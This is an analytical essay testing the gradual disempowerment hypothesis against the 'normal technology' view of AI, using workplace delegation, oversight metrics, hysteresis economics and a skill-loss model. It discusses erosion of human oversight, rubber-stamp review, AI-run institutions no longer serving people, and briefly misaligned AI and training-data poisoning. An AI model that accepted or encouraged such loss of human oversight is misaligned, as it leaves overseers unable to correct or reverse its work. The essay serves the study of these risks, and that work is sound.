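# Testing gradual disempowerment predictions against workplace evidence, 2023 to 2026

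## Two accounts of what happens when work is handed to AI

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose control of their societies to artificial intelligence (AI) without any AI system seizing it. People would hand over work and decisions in many small steps, each sensible to whoever took it, until companies, governments and cultural life no longer depended on human beings and had little reason to serve them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the hypothesis and stated it most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The main rival account is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly, over decades, and people to stay in charge of it.

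Both accounts extend far into the future, but they start with someone in an organisation who stops doing a task and lets an AI system do it. Since 2023 this has happened often enough to leave records.

### From chat assistants to agents

Delegation means handing an AI system a task or decision that a person in the organisation used to handle. The amount of work delegated varies widely. For example, a clerk at a wholesaler might check suppliers' invoices against the firm's orders and release the payments. In 2023 she would most likely have met AI as a chat assistant, a program such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answers typed requests. She could paste in a muddled letter from a supplier, ask for a draft reply, correct it and send it. She would be delegating only the drafting and would still make every decision herself.

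Software companies then built the same kind of model into office programs. The accounting package proposes which order each invoice belongs to, and the clerk clicks to accept. By 2025 and 2026 vendors were selling agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own and operate other software. An agent at the wholesaler opens the post, matches the invoices, writes to suppliers about discrepancies and queues the payments. The clerk sees the large sums and whatever the agent flags.

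How much a clerk still controls depends on her oversight as well as on the agent's share of the work. Human oversight means a person examining an AI system's output or action with the ability, time and authority to reject it. A clerk with four hundred approvals to complete in a morning lacks the time. If she joined after the agent was introduced and has never matched an invoice herself, she may lack the ability. A manager who treats each rejection as a delay takes away her authority, even if the written procedures grant it. The amount of work a firm delegates does not determine how much oversight it keeps.

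### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why large institutions serve ordinary people to the extent that they do. They call an institution "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, and they think two things keep institutions aligned. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other, which nobody has to intend, is that institutions need human labour and thought to function, so they have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing.

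Firms depend on people for labour and spending, and people depend on firms for wages and goods. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. The wholesaler pays its clerk because it needs the invoices checked. She spends her wages, and other firms stock what she wants to buy, so the arrangement benefits her even though nobody designed it to.

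States similarly depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as historical evidence. These states live on oil or similar income, so they can be less responsive to their citizens. Culture has also depended on people, because beliefs and practices have always needed human carriers. A creed that ruined its followers therefore tended to disappear with them.

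The next step in the argument is that AI removes the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may compete across nearly all mental work. Firms then have reasons to keep replacing people, including competition, the low cost of copying software, weak regulation and a shrinking incentive to train anyone. As the need for people falls, both sources of influence weaken. A strike has little force against an employer that can run without the strikers, and households without wages have less to spend, which reduces their influence over what the economy produces. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, AI systems may also pursue the reward more effectively than people did.

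Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the economy, culture and the state will keep one another in check, for example through a government restraining firms that have stopped serving people. First, influence between the three does not inherently favour human welfare. The tobacco industry, for instance, used its money to influence both legislators and public opinion. Second, the incentives to replace people apply in all three areas at once. Third, trying to fix the problem in one area can move it to another. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depends on their work or taxes. The economic problem then becomes a political one that citizens have less leverage to solve.

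The argument leads to one of two outcomes. Under relative disempowerment, people may be rich in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get land, energy or food in an economy that no longer runs for their benefit, and extinction becomes possible. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, said in an August 2025 interview that the danger of disempowerment remains even if every AI does exactly what people tell it to do.

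Some of these steps have more support than others. The idea that institutions respond to the people they need is familiar in political history, and the rentier state is at least a real example. The account of what happens when an entire society stops needing human work is extrapolation because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has ever seen a society without that need.

Parts of the argument are older than the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. In 2019, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested that machine learning would make society better at getting "what we can measure", leading to a slow catastrophe, and that influence-seeking patterns inside such systems might later cause sudden breakdowns. In 2023, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web", in which firms automate internally to move faster and prefer to trade with other fully automated firms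 because those deals also close faster. Eventually the firms supply one another in a closed loop, and neither production nor consumption gives them a reason to protect people. Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument to culture and the state, and claimed that changes in each area disable the remedies available in the others.

### The case for a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread by ordinary diffusion, in which users adopt, adjust and abandon a technology as its costs and benefits change. They class AI as a "normal" technology alongside electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean "minor".

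The case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* depends on distinguishing methods, applications and adoption, which move at different paces but which news coverage tends to merge. In a slide talk with the same title, Narayanan gave an example from programming. Large language models are the method, and a code editor built on them is the product. Individuals who use the editor to make simple apps are early adopters, and software might become extremely personalised later, once habits have adapted to the tool. He stressed the gap between models and products, and warned that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful.

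A model may read the wholesaler's invoices without error in a test, but the firm still has to connect it to the bank, satisfy the auditor, settle who bears the loss from a double payment and rewrite the clerk's job. Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories, where the large gains came only after owners had reorganised whole plants around electric motors. Rapid reorganisation of work would therefore refute the account, but rapid progress in the models does not.

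Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to remain primarily with people and organisations even when AI is far more advanced. They consider "superintelligence", as people usually conceive it, incoherent. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of their essay, highlights the consequence for employment, which is that a growing share of people's jobs will consist of controlling AI. The clerk would become a supervisor who sets the agent's payment limits, samples its decisions and investigates the odd ones. The critic also thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor underrate how much superintelligent AI could change, and suspects that their essay is popular because readers would like it to be true. That may be correct, but the reasons for the essay's popularity don't affect whether the clerk ends up supervising.

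On this account, markets, courts and legislatures correct problems with AI as they have corrected earlier problems. A wholesaler whose AI agent pays forged invoices loses money, and either restricts the agent or gives the work back to the clerk. Unpaid suppliers can sue. Legislators can write rules when the damage falls on outsiders who can neither sue nor take their business elsewhere. These corrections do not make the transition painless. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against the harms of present-day AI, which the reviewer says include labour displacement.

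Both accounts expect organisations to delegate more work to AI, and both allow for large effects. They disagree about human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to run at a scale "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee", and they expect firms that insist on strict oversight to lose business to firms that do not. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing number of people to oversee AI for a living.

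### Resistance and reversal

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes the gradual argument from a sociological perspective. He objects that its feedback loops are "exclusively" reinforcing, with no negative feedback to slow or reverse the process. He makes the same objection to Atoosa Kasirzadeh's related scenario, in which many smaller AI harms accumulate into a collapse. People appear in both accounts as onlookers.

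He argues that history gives little reason to expect such passivity. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to poison training data and the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America, which demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers could. He also expects the effects to differ between countries. The European Union, with its tradition of workers' rights and social insurance, may handle the disruption quite differently from the United States.

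The word "exclusively" goes too far. Kulveit and colleagues ask why humans would not notice and coordinate, and they list remedies, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue. But they expect most such limits to be stopgaps, because the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and because countries that hold back may lose ground to countries that do not. Their account therefore includes resistance but expects it mostly to fail. Jedlička is right that they do not discuss how a conflict would unfold, who would organise it or under what conditions it might succeed. They deal with revolution mainly by supposing that AI-equipped security forces could prevent one.

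The mechanisms Jedlička lists do not all support his own view. One is lock-in, in which a choice becomes hard to undo once money, routines and other people's plans depend on it. A wholesaler that has rebuilt its accounts office around an agent is a small example, and it would support Kulveit's side. Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for an extended period before unrest broke out, seemingly from nowhere. This makes his view more realistic but much harder to test, since a few quiet years would not count against it.

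### Who loses, and whether anyone could stop it

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post of self-described rough notes, raised a different set of objections and drew replies from people writing as the paper's authors. The critic mainly objects that convincing versions of the argument become arguments about other risks, because they either rely on misaligned AI, meaning systems that do not serve the people they are supposed to serve, or end with a few humans holding nearly all the power. Wages may vanish, the critic argues, but humans will still own capital, and their AI systems can invest it for them. The critic accepts that scenarios in which every human loses power even though AI alignment is solved are coherent, but guesses that they are perhaps ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

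Kulveit answered that ownership depends on the state to enforce it, so a population living on dividends or benefits relies on the state more than one living on wages. Another commenter, replying on his behalf, used theft as an example. Someone who loses her savings but can still work does not starve, while a pensioner who loses her pension may. This is a good reply where most people are concerned, but it does less to explain how those who run the state would also lose their power. Kulveit used the British crown to show that formal authority can outlast real authority by centuries, since officials still collect revenue in the monarch's name although the monarch no longer controls it.

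A reader objected to the example because English kings lost their powers through open conflict rather than imperceptible drift. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way with those precedents in mind. The correction supports Jedlička more than it supports either party to the exchange, because it suggests that large transfers of power tend to involve such conflict.

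The critic also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent and an aligned system might serve them better than they serve themselves. The wholesaler's agent may well catch more forged invoices than the clerk did. Kulveit responded by asking whom the system is aligned to. An agent that faithfully pursues an institution's interests may leave everyone in it, including the nominal head, approving decisions that none of them really makes.

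Two further exchanges are more relevant to the evidence. A co-author argued that economic and cultural power are tightly coupled and could easily weaken each other instead of preserving human influence. The critic answered that the paper had not made clear why an economy, a culture and a state that start out working reasonably well would not keep each other that way. The critic was relying on people's strong incentive to keep power and, with luck, on truthful advice from AI systems. The co-author expected people to give up long-term control for short-term wealth and power, and each such trade to push others into doing the same. Neither measured these pressures, and much of the argument depends on which is stronger.

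In the original post, the critic also suggested waiting until the problem appears, arguing that a gradual process gives people time to study it and respond, and that the tools for responding will improve. Kulveit and colleagues had already warned that disempowerment may undermine the usual ways of correcting course. In the thread, a co-author said that the dynamics were already at work in the race between AI developers. Waiting is a sound policy only if the early steps can still be undone once their effects are clear.

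### How much of the argument an office can test

Workplace data can test only the early steps of the argument for gradual disempowerment. Records from firms can show whether people hand over tasks and decisions, whether the people who remain keep a practical say over the results, and whether an organisation can take the work back when it wants to. They cannot show whether a government still answers to its citizens once it no longer depends on their taxes, or whether three weakened institutions would weaken one another further.

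Even a clear result on the early links would leave much unsettled. If delegation proved hard to undo, that would fit the forum critic's prediction as well as Kulveit's, because the influence the clerk loses may pass to the wholesaler's owner. Evidence that delegation is easy to undo would do more to weaken Kulveit's argument, since each later link assumes that the early handovers last. But firms that took work back between 2023 and 2026 were judging the AI they had at the time, and Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on systems that outperform people at nearly everything.

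## Turning the accounts into predictions that can fail

Both accounts expect delegation to grow, so evidence of growing use does little to distinguish them. A useful test needs an observation that is likely under one account and unlikely under the other, which is hard to find. At a workshop in July 2025, Kapoor and others spent two days looking for near-term disagreements between his view of AI as normal technology and *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. Both camps reported in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that they failed to find any. Until AI can do virtually everything that top humans do, both sides expected industries to hand over tasks slowly, as firms came to trust the systems and built new workflows around them.

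Kulveit and colleagues' argument has the same difficulty, because much of what they expect early on looks like the ordinary spread of a technology. Their account of why firms hand work over to AI is more specific, so it is the best place to look for predictions.

### Four pressures on an employer

Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures that would keep moving work from people to AI. One is competition, which they expect to penalise strict human oversight as AI gets better and faster at purchasing or investment decisions. For example, a wholesaler that waits for a clerk to approve each payment would pay more for the same stock than a rival whose AI agent earns a discount by paying suppliers the same day.

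Agents are also easier to scale than staff. A good accounts clerk takes years to train, but the wholesaler can run another copy of an agent for just the price of the computing power. When its orders double, running more copies is cheaper than hiring, and each remaining person has more payments to watch.

Kulveit and colleagues also point to governance gaps, where rules for AI lag behind its use. The wholesaler pays payroll taxes on its clerk and must follow employment law. Few comparable duties apply to an agent, so the agent would be cheaper even if the two did the work equally well for the same basic cost.

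Anticipatory disinvestment happens when an employer cuts hiring or training for human skills because it expects AI to replace them, before AI has done so. Suppose the wholesaler's finance director stops taking trainees because she thinks AI agents will run the accounts office within three years. Acting on that expectation weakens the human alternative whether or not the agents arrive on time. If they are late, the firm is short of clerks, and if they are on time, it may have nobody who can check their work.

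Competition is the easiest of these pressures to understand, and readers have tended to reduce the whole argument to it. Raymond Douglas, who wrote the paper with Kulveit and colleagues, objected to that reading in a list of research projects he published in May 2025. He thinks societies already contain patterns that accumulate influence without competition, and that technology can lead people to harm themselves without any competitive gain. So a finding that competition plays little part in delegation would be evidence against one mechanism but not against others. For example, a manager may give invoice checking to an AI agent simply because she is tired of supervising the people who do it.

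### What anyone measures

Kulveit and colleagues also proposed indicators to monitor, including AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. Few of these exist as regular statistics. Douglas said that developing such indicators was the project he most wished he could do himself, but admitted that he was making no effort to do it. Almost a year later, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, still found no widely accepted metric for the erosion of human decision-making.

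No statistical office appears to publish an AI share of GDP. National accounts divide income between labour and capital, so whatever an AI agent earns for a wholesaler is counted in the profits of the wholesaler or the software vendor. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest proposal, but it covers only one small industry. It lists fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI companies have automated their own research, including the share of research spending that goes to computing. A company could calculate this share from its own accounts, but the figure would need careful interpretation, because a company that builds larger models will spend more on computing even if it replaces nobody.

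The closest official figures for decisions come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. Three-quarters of the firms surveyed used AI. According to Tech Monitor, 55% of the uses they reported involved some automated decision-making, 24% were semi-autonomous, with people involved in critical decisions, and 2% were fully autonomous.

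These percentages count uses of AI rather than decisions, and they don't distinguish major decisions from minor ones. If a bank had one autonomous system that cleared a million card payments a day and forty-nine non-autonomous systems that each drafted one memo a week, its autonomous share would be 2%. A June 2026 report by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, cited by CIO Dive, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms had given the agents autonomy. But the 93% includes any firm that grants some autonomy somewhere, while the earlier 2% is a share of AI uses, so the two surveys don't show a rise from 2% to 93%.

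Repeating the Bank's questions would be more useful. The Bank and the FCA have opened a 2026 round that includes agents, with results expected by the end of the year, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, a client notice from the law firm Burges Salmon. Family Wealth Report noted that a review prepared for the FCA in 2026 also recommended monitoring the move to autonomous models.

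No one seems to have published a measure of unsupervised spending. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies keep permission lists, which record which actions their AI systems may take alone and which need human approval. An ordinary firm could do the same. The wholesaler's list would show that the agent may pay up to, say, £2,000 without approval, and its payment records would show how much the agent actually spent within that limit. Before anyone could combine lists from different firms, the firms would have to agree on which actions to include and keep the lists up to date.

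Moon and Boudreaux take a more abstract approach, borrowed from the mathematics of voting. A group of decision-makers is decisive if its members can settle a matter whenever they agree, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Before the wholesaler bought its agent, a payment might have needed both the clerk and the finance director, who together formed a minimal decisive group. Now the agent settles small payments alone, and the agent and the director settle large ones together. They propose tracking how minimal decisive groups are distributed, how small they are and who belongs to them. Their model has an end point at which a single minimal group decides everything.

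The model also allows for AI systems that shape which options reach a human decision-maker, as when a clerk sees only the invoices that an agent flags. It is hard to apply to a real office, because anyone who reads the groups off the firm's written procedures will count a clerk as a decision-maker even if the clerk approves four hundred payments a morning without opening them.

### Five predictions

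The four pressures lead to five predictions about workplaces. Organisations will delegate more deeply to AI, people will check its work less, firms that keep people in charge will fall behind competitors, skills and institutional knowledge will erode, and reversals will become rarer and costlier. Institutional knowledge is what staff know about their organisation's processes, history and exceptions, most of which has never been written down. A reversal happens when an organisation returns delegated work to people, and its cost includes money, time and lost output. A firm that rehires staff but keeps the AI system has made a partial reversal.

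| Gradual disempowerment predicts | Ordinary diffusion predicts | Measure | Result against gradual disempowerment | Result against ordinary diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation deepens | Delegation grows slowly and unevenly, and recedes where it does not pay | Share of tasks that AI completes with no human step, in the same firms over time | Delegation stalls or shrinks on tasks that AI does as well as people and more cheaply | Firms reorganise whole departments around AI within a few years, across many industries |
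| Checking declines | Checking falls where AI has proved reliable and holds up where errors are expensive | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and time per item, by stakes | Reviewers keep catching errors as the volume of work grows | Checking falls on high-stakes work although AI makes as many serious errors as before |
| Firms that keep people in charge lose ground | Careful firms do as well or better where they pay for their own errors | Growth and survival of AI-using firms with strict and with light review, within one industry | Strict firms hold or gain market share | Strict firms lose share even where liability is clear |
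| Skills and institutional knowledge erode | Obsolete skills fade, and employers keep or rebuild those they need | Staff performance without AI; training and junior hiring | Staff work unaided as well as before, and firms keep training | Firms lose skills they still need and cannot replace them |
| Reversals become rarer and costlier | Reversals follow costs and benefits, at any stage | Cost and frequency of reversals, by length of delegation | Long delegations cost no more to undo than short ones | Cost climbs with time, and firms keep AI systems they would rather drop |

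The prediction about delegation is the least informative of the five, because the accounts differ mainly over how fast delegation grows. Adoption figures are also hard to interpret. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online forum post, points out that they do not separate uses of AI that give people more control from uses that take it away. For example, a programmer who has AI write all her code may control more software than she did before. The post recommends combining adoption figures with interviews of the people who do the work.

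Less checking can also be harmless. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight an organisation needs and the oversight it achieves. If the wholesaler's agent used to misread one invoice in fifty and now misreads one in five thousand, the clerk can check less without widening the gap. If the agent also starts paying much larger sums, the need for checking may rise again. A fall in review time is therefore hard to interpret without the error rate and the size of the possible losses. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the share of AI outputs with defects at each level of oversight, which would show the gap more directly, although they rate this among their most laborious metrics.

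Planted errors are a more direct way to find out whether people are checking. A manager slips forged invoices into the clerk's queue and counts how many she stops. The forum post proposes this as a test for rubber-stamping, and it works even if the clerk believes she reads everything. One reply to the post noted that the test can miss institutional causes of failure. The clerk may spot the forgery and keep quiet because she fears being blamed for a delayed payment, or she may report it to a department that takes three weeks to respond. Planted errors therefore test whether she has the ability and time to catch a bad invoice more than whether she has the authority to reject it.

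The prediction about competition concerns firms that all use AI but keep different amounts of human control over it. *Who's in Charge? (2026)*, a study of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. Such teams could be more efficient than people working without AI even if AI had distorted the judgement of the people in them, so comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not would mostly show whether AI is useful.

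The prediction also depends on the industry. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that market incentives can favour safety where harms are traceable and the law holds someone liable, as in aviation, but not where those conditions are missing, as in social media. A wholesaler that pays a forged invoice loses its own money, so ordinary diffusion predicts that careful wholesalers will do well enough. It doesn't predict this in industries where a company's mistakes harm other people instead. If careful firms lost ground only in such industries, the result would fit both accounts.

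For skills, researchers have to separate anticipatory disinvestment from ordinary adjustment. A firm that stops training invoice clerks after an agent has done the work well for two years is making an ordinary adjustment. The distinctive claim is that employers cut training or hiring before AI can do the work, so the evidence has to include the date of the cut, what AI could do at that date and, ideally, the employer's reason. Without this information, a fall in junior hiring could just as easily be the result of high interest rates or a weak market.

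The prediction about reversals comes closest to the central claim, though Kulveit and colleagues never put it in terms of offices. It follows if delegation uses up the skills and records that a firm would need to take the work back. Reversibility matters because permanent disempowerment of living people, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* defines it, requires both a loss of meaningful influence and the permanent absence of any realistic way to restore it. The analysis says that dependence need not lead to this. A wholesaler may depend completely on its agent, as it does on electricity, and still be able to rebuild an accounts office in six months. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require them to keep the necessary expertise.

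Counting reversals is a poor substitute for that assessment. If AI products improved, reversals would become rarer under either account, because fewer firms would regret buying them. It is more revealing to measure how the cost of a reversal changes with how long a firm has delegated the work, but this is much harder to find out.

### How much a finding should count

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly an observation favours one account over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first account is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio near 1 means the observation decides nothing. To update, one multiplies the odds held before the observation by the ratio:

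new odds = old odds × P(observation | gradual disempowerment) ÷ P(observation | ordinary diffusion)

The numbers in the following table are invented. Each entry in the last column is calculated for a reader who initially thinks the two accounts are equally likely.

| Observation (invented example) | Probability under gradual disempowerment | Probability under ordinary diffusion | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability for gradual disempowerment |
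|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption rises | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Reversal cost rises with length of delegation | 0.80 | 0.25 | 3.2 | 76% |
| Reversal cost does not rise with length of delegation | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 21% |

Evidence of rising adoption changes the probability the reader gives gradual disempowerment by about one percentage point, however steep the rise looks, because it was expected under both accounts. Evidence about reversal cost changes that probability by more than 25 points, up or down. A more sceptical reader who began at 20% would end at about 44% after learning that reversal cost rises. She would still think ordinary diffusion more likely, but her odds would have shifted by the same factor as the first reader's.

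Measurement errors weaken the evidence. Suppose a survey reports rising costs in 80% of the cases where costs do rise, but also in 30% of the cases where they do not. The chance of such a report is then 0.70 under gradual disempowerment (0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30) and 0.425 under ordinary diffusion (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.30). The ratio drops from 3.2 with perfect measurement to about 1.6 with this survey.

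Readers also cannot multiply the ratios freely, because some findings overlap. If reviewers at a firm miss planted errors because they have forgotten how to do the work, the decline in checking and the loss of skill are largely the same fact, and counting both at full strength would exaggerate the case. Another limit is that the method compares only two accounts. Jedlička's forecast of quiet years followed by revolt is a third, and it could be true while the odds between the other two rise and fall.

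The biggest weakness is that somebody has to supply the probabilities. A historian of business software might object to the 0.25 in the table, since firms have always found it harder to remove a system the longer they have run it, and few could now return to paper ledgers. If she put the figure at 0.70, the ratio would fall to about 1.1 and she would learn almost nothing from the finding. Stating the probabilities shows where people disagree but does not settle the disagreement. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, reported a similar problem from a workshop on automated AI research. The experts there held different assumptions about how such research works, so new data might not be enough to bring them to agree.

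### How the test can go wrong

Kulveit and colleagues give no dates, and their claims are conditional on AI becoming more competitive than people. That condition is reasonable in a paper about incentives, but it makes the claims harder to check. If the wholesaler abandons its agent and rehires two clerks, a defender of the paper can reply that the agent was not yet good enough for the argument to apply. The reply may be correct, but it becomes an evasion if defenders use it for every reversal while counting every lasting deployment as support. One remedy is to decide beforehand which cases qualify, such as those where the firm's own records showed the AI doing the job as well as staff for less money.

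The ordinary diffusion account can escape refutation just as easily. Slow adoption confirms it, and a supporter can attribute fast adoption to enthusiasts whose habits will not spread. Because it expects change over decades, it can fit nearly any three years of data. In the Asterisk essay, Narayanan and Kapoor do accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if "strong AGI" is developed and deployed within a decade. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people do, as well as top humans and more cheaply. That test covers what AI can do and how widely people deploy it, but not whether the wholesaler could still take its invoices back.

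Timing is a further problem. The paper on gradual disempowerment appeared in January 2025 and *AI as Normal Technology* in April, when ChatGPT had been in offices for two years and the writers of both already knew how early adoption had gone. Their accounts can explain 2023 and 2024 but not predict them, so a good fit with those years is weaker evidence than a good fit with 2025 and 2026. Older versions of the argument do somewhat better, since Critch and Russell published their "production web" in 2023 and Christiano wrote in 2019, but neither described everyday office work such as accounting. Anyone who draws up workplace predictions in 2026 also has the benefit of hindsight, having read about companies that cut staff for AI and then hired again. The 2026 round of the Bank of England's survey would be a cleaner test, provided that both sides state their predictions before the results come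 out.

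## How a ratchet would differ from reversible diffusion

Under either account, a firm that gives work back to people has to pay to hire staff, train them and disentangle its software, so it may keep an AI system for a while after it stops being profitable. Economists observed this reluctance long before AI reached offices. Rising reversal costs would favour gradual disempowerment only if they exceeded the ordinary costs behind this reluctance.

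### One firm's decision

Suppose an insurer pays its claims team $1m a year, and a vendor offers an AI system that can do the same work. Adopting the system would cost a one-time $200,000 to connect it to the insurer's records and pay severance. Restoring the team later would cost $500,000. The insurer's cost of capital is 10% a year, so a single payment of $200,000 is equivalent to $20,000 every year.

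The insurer adopts the system if it costs less than $980,000 a year, because the saving then exceeds $20,000. Once spent, the $200,000 has no bearing on later decisions. Going back would cost $500,000, equivalent to $50,000 a year, so the insurer reverses only if the system costs more than $1.05m a year. If the system costs $1m a year, an insurer that already uses it keeps it, but an otherwise identical insurer that still has its team does not adopt it. Economists call this hysteresis, a gap between the conditions that lead an organisation to adopt something and those that lead it to give it up.

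The calculation assumes that the insurer expects today's price to last. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Avinash Dixit, 1989) models a firm that faces a randomly moving price and can enter or leave a market at a cost. The firm has a reason to wait before doing either, because the price may soon move back and make the expense pointless. Waiting pushes the entry and exit prices further apart, and Dixit found significant hysteresis even when the costs of entry and exit were small.

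By the same method, if the price of AI has no trend but typically moves by about 20% in a year, the insurer should adopt AI when its price is below roughly $770,000 and reverse the decision when it is above roughly $1.37m. Real firms seem to behave this way. Dixit (1992) noted in *Investment and Hysteresis* that firms hold off investing until prices are well above their long-run costs, and stay in business for long periods while making losses.

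Now suppose the claims team's knowledge disappears after the staff leave. Nobody remembers why certain clinics' bills need a second look, and new recruits have to work it out from old files. If restoring the team now costs $3m, the insurer will keep the system unless it costs at least $1.3m a year, even if the price is steady.

| Case | Cost of restoring the team | Adopts AI below (per year) | Gives AI up above (per year) | Gap |
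|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady price | $500,000 | $980,000 | $1.05m | $70,000 |
| Steady price, knowledge lost | $3m | $980,000 | $1.3m | $320,000 |
| Unpredictable price | $500,000 | about $770,000 | about $1.37m | about $600,000 |

The gap is widest for the insurer that has lost no knowledge but faces an unpredictable price. Some hysteresis is therefore normal, and even a large amount is not evidence of a ratchet. In a ratchet, delegation itself raises the cost of undoing delegation, so the gap should widen as delegation continues. If restoring the team costs another $500,000 for each year that the AI has done its work, the cost reaches $3m after five years, and the price at which the insurer would reverse the delegation rises by $50,000 a year.

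An insurer that foresaw this would count the future cost before adopting the system and would want a lower price. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), an economic model of automation, describes similar caution. Its firms may automate because they expect other firms to do so and demand to shrink before they can next reorganise. The cost of rebuilding a team, which includes recruitment, training and lost organisational capital, makes them less willing to automate, since they might later have to reverse the change. A ratchet would therefore affect more firms if they failed to foresee this cost, or if the manager who adopts the system will have left before the firm has to pay it.

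### Technologies that improve with use

Lock-in can also happen without any loss of human skill. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two technologies that compete for users who arrive in random order and have different preferences. Each technology improves as more people adopt it, because experience leads to better designs. If chance gives one a large enough early lead, even people who would have preferred the other choose the leader, and a small subsidy no longer changes the outcome. Where returns diminish, as when hydroelectric power runs out of good dam sites, the effect of early luck fades and the two technologies usually share the market. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), adds that expectations about later users' choices can make lock-in worse.

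AI systems may well improve with use in this way. But Arthur's users choose once and keep their choice, so his model is better at explaining why newcomers follow the crowd than why existing users cannot leave. The ratchet in the gradual disempowerment argument requires the human alternative to get worse, whereas an insurer could be locked in to one vendor's system even if its former claims staff could still do the work.

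### A model of lost skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to describe that decline mathematically. The three electrical engineers, who work at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, use two equations. H is what people can do without AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. D is the share of tasks they delegate, and K is the AI system's capability on the same scale as H. The first equation gives the speed at which human capability changes:

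dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Everything before the minus sign describes learning, and α sets its pace. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, which is why 1 − D appears. The factor 1 − H slows learning near mastery. The factor H + ε makes people learn faster the more they already know, and the small constant ε, usually 0.01, lets someone with no skill begin. The last term describes forgetting, which grows with the share of work people delegate and with how much skill they have, and β sets its pace.

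The second equation gives the speed at which delegation changes:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD̄D(1 − D)

In the first term, people delegate more when the AI outperforms them and less when they outperform it, and γ measures how strongly they respond. The second term is peer pressure, where D̄ is the average level of delegation in the population and δ is the strength of its influence. Peer pressure can only increase delegation, however poorly the AI performs. The factor D(1 − D) slows both effects when almost nobody delegates or almost everybody does.

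The equations have two stable end states. In one, people keep their full capability and delegate nothing, which is stable as long as K is below 1. In the other, they lose all capability and delegate everything, which is stable at any K. People who start with enough capability and little enough delegation drift towards the first state, and everyone else drifts towards the second.

Park and colleagues also simulated 100 individuals, with some randomness in how each one learns, forgets and delegates. They ran the simulation 50 times at each of 50 values of K and averaged the capability remaining after 200 steps. The average stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, then fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They identify the steepest part of the decline, near K = 0.85, as a critical threshold beyond which a small improvement in AI makes human capability collapse.

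If this were right, the ratchet would be severe. Organisations would see little harm while AI was improving, then lose the ability to reverse course over a narrow range of further improvement.

### Testing the model

The dependent state follows from the form of the equations. At full delegation, 1 − D is zero, so nobody learns anything, and the same factor in the second equation stops delegation from changing. Small departures from this state also die away, because people with no skill perform worse than the AI and all their peers delegate. This holds even when K is close to zero, so people would remain wholly dependent on an AI system that could do almost nothing. Park and colleagues are strictly correct that irreversibility emerges from the mathematics and that they did not assume it, but it emerges because nobody in the model can hire an expert, open a training course or order staff to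 do some of the work themselves.

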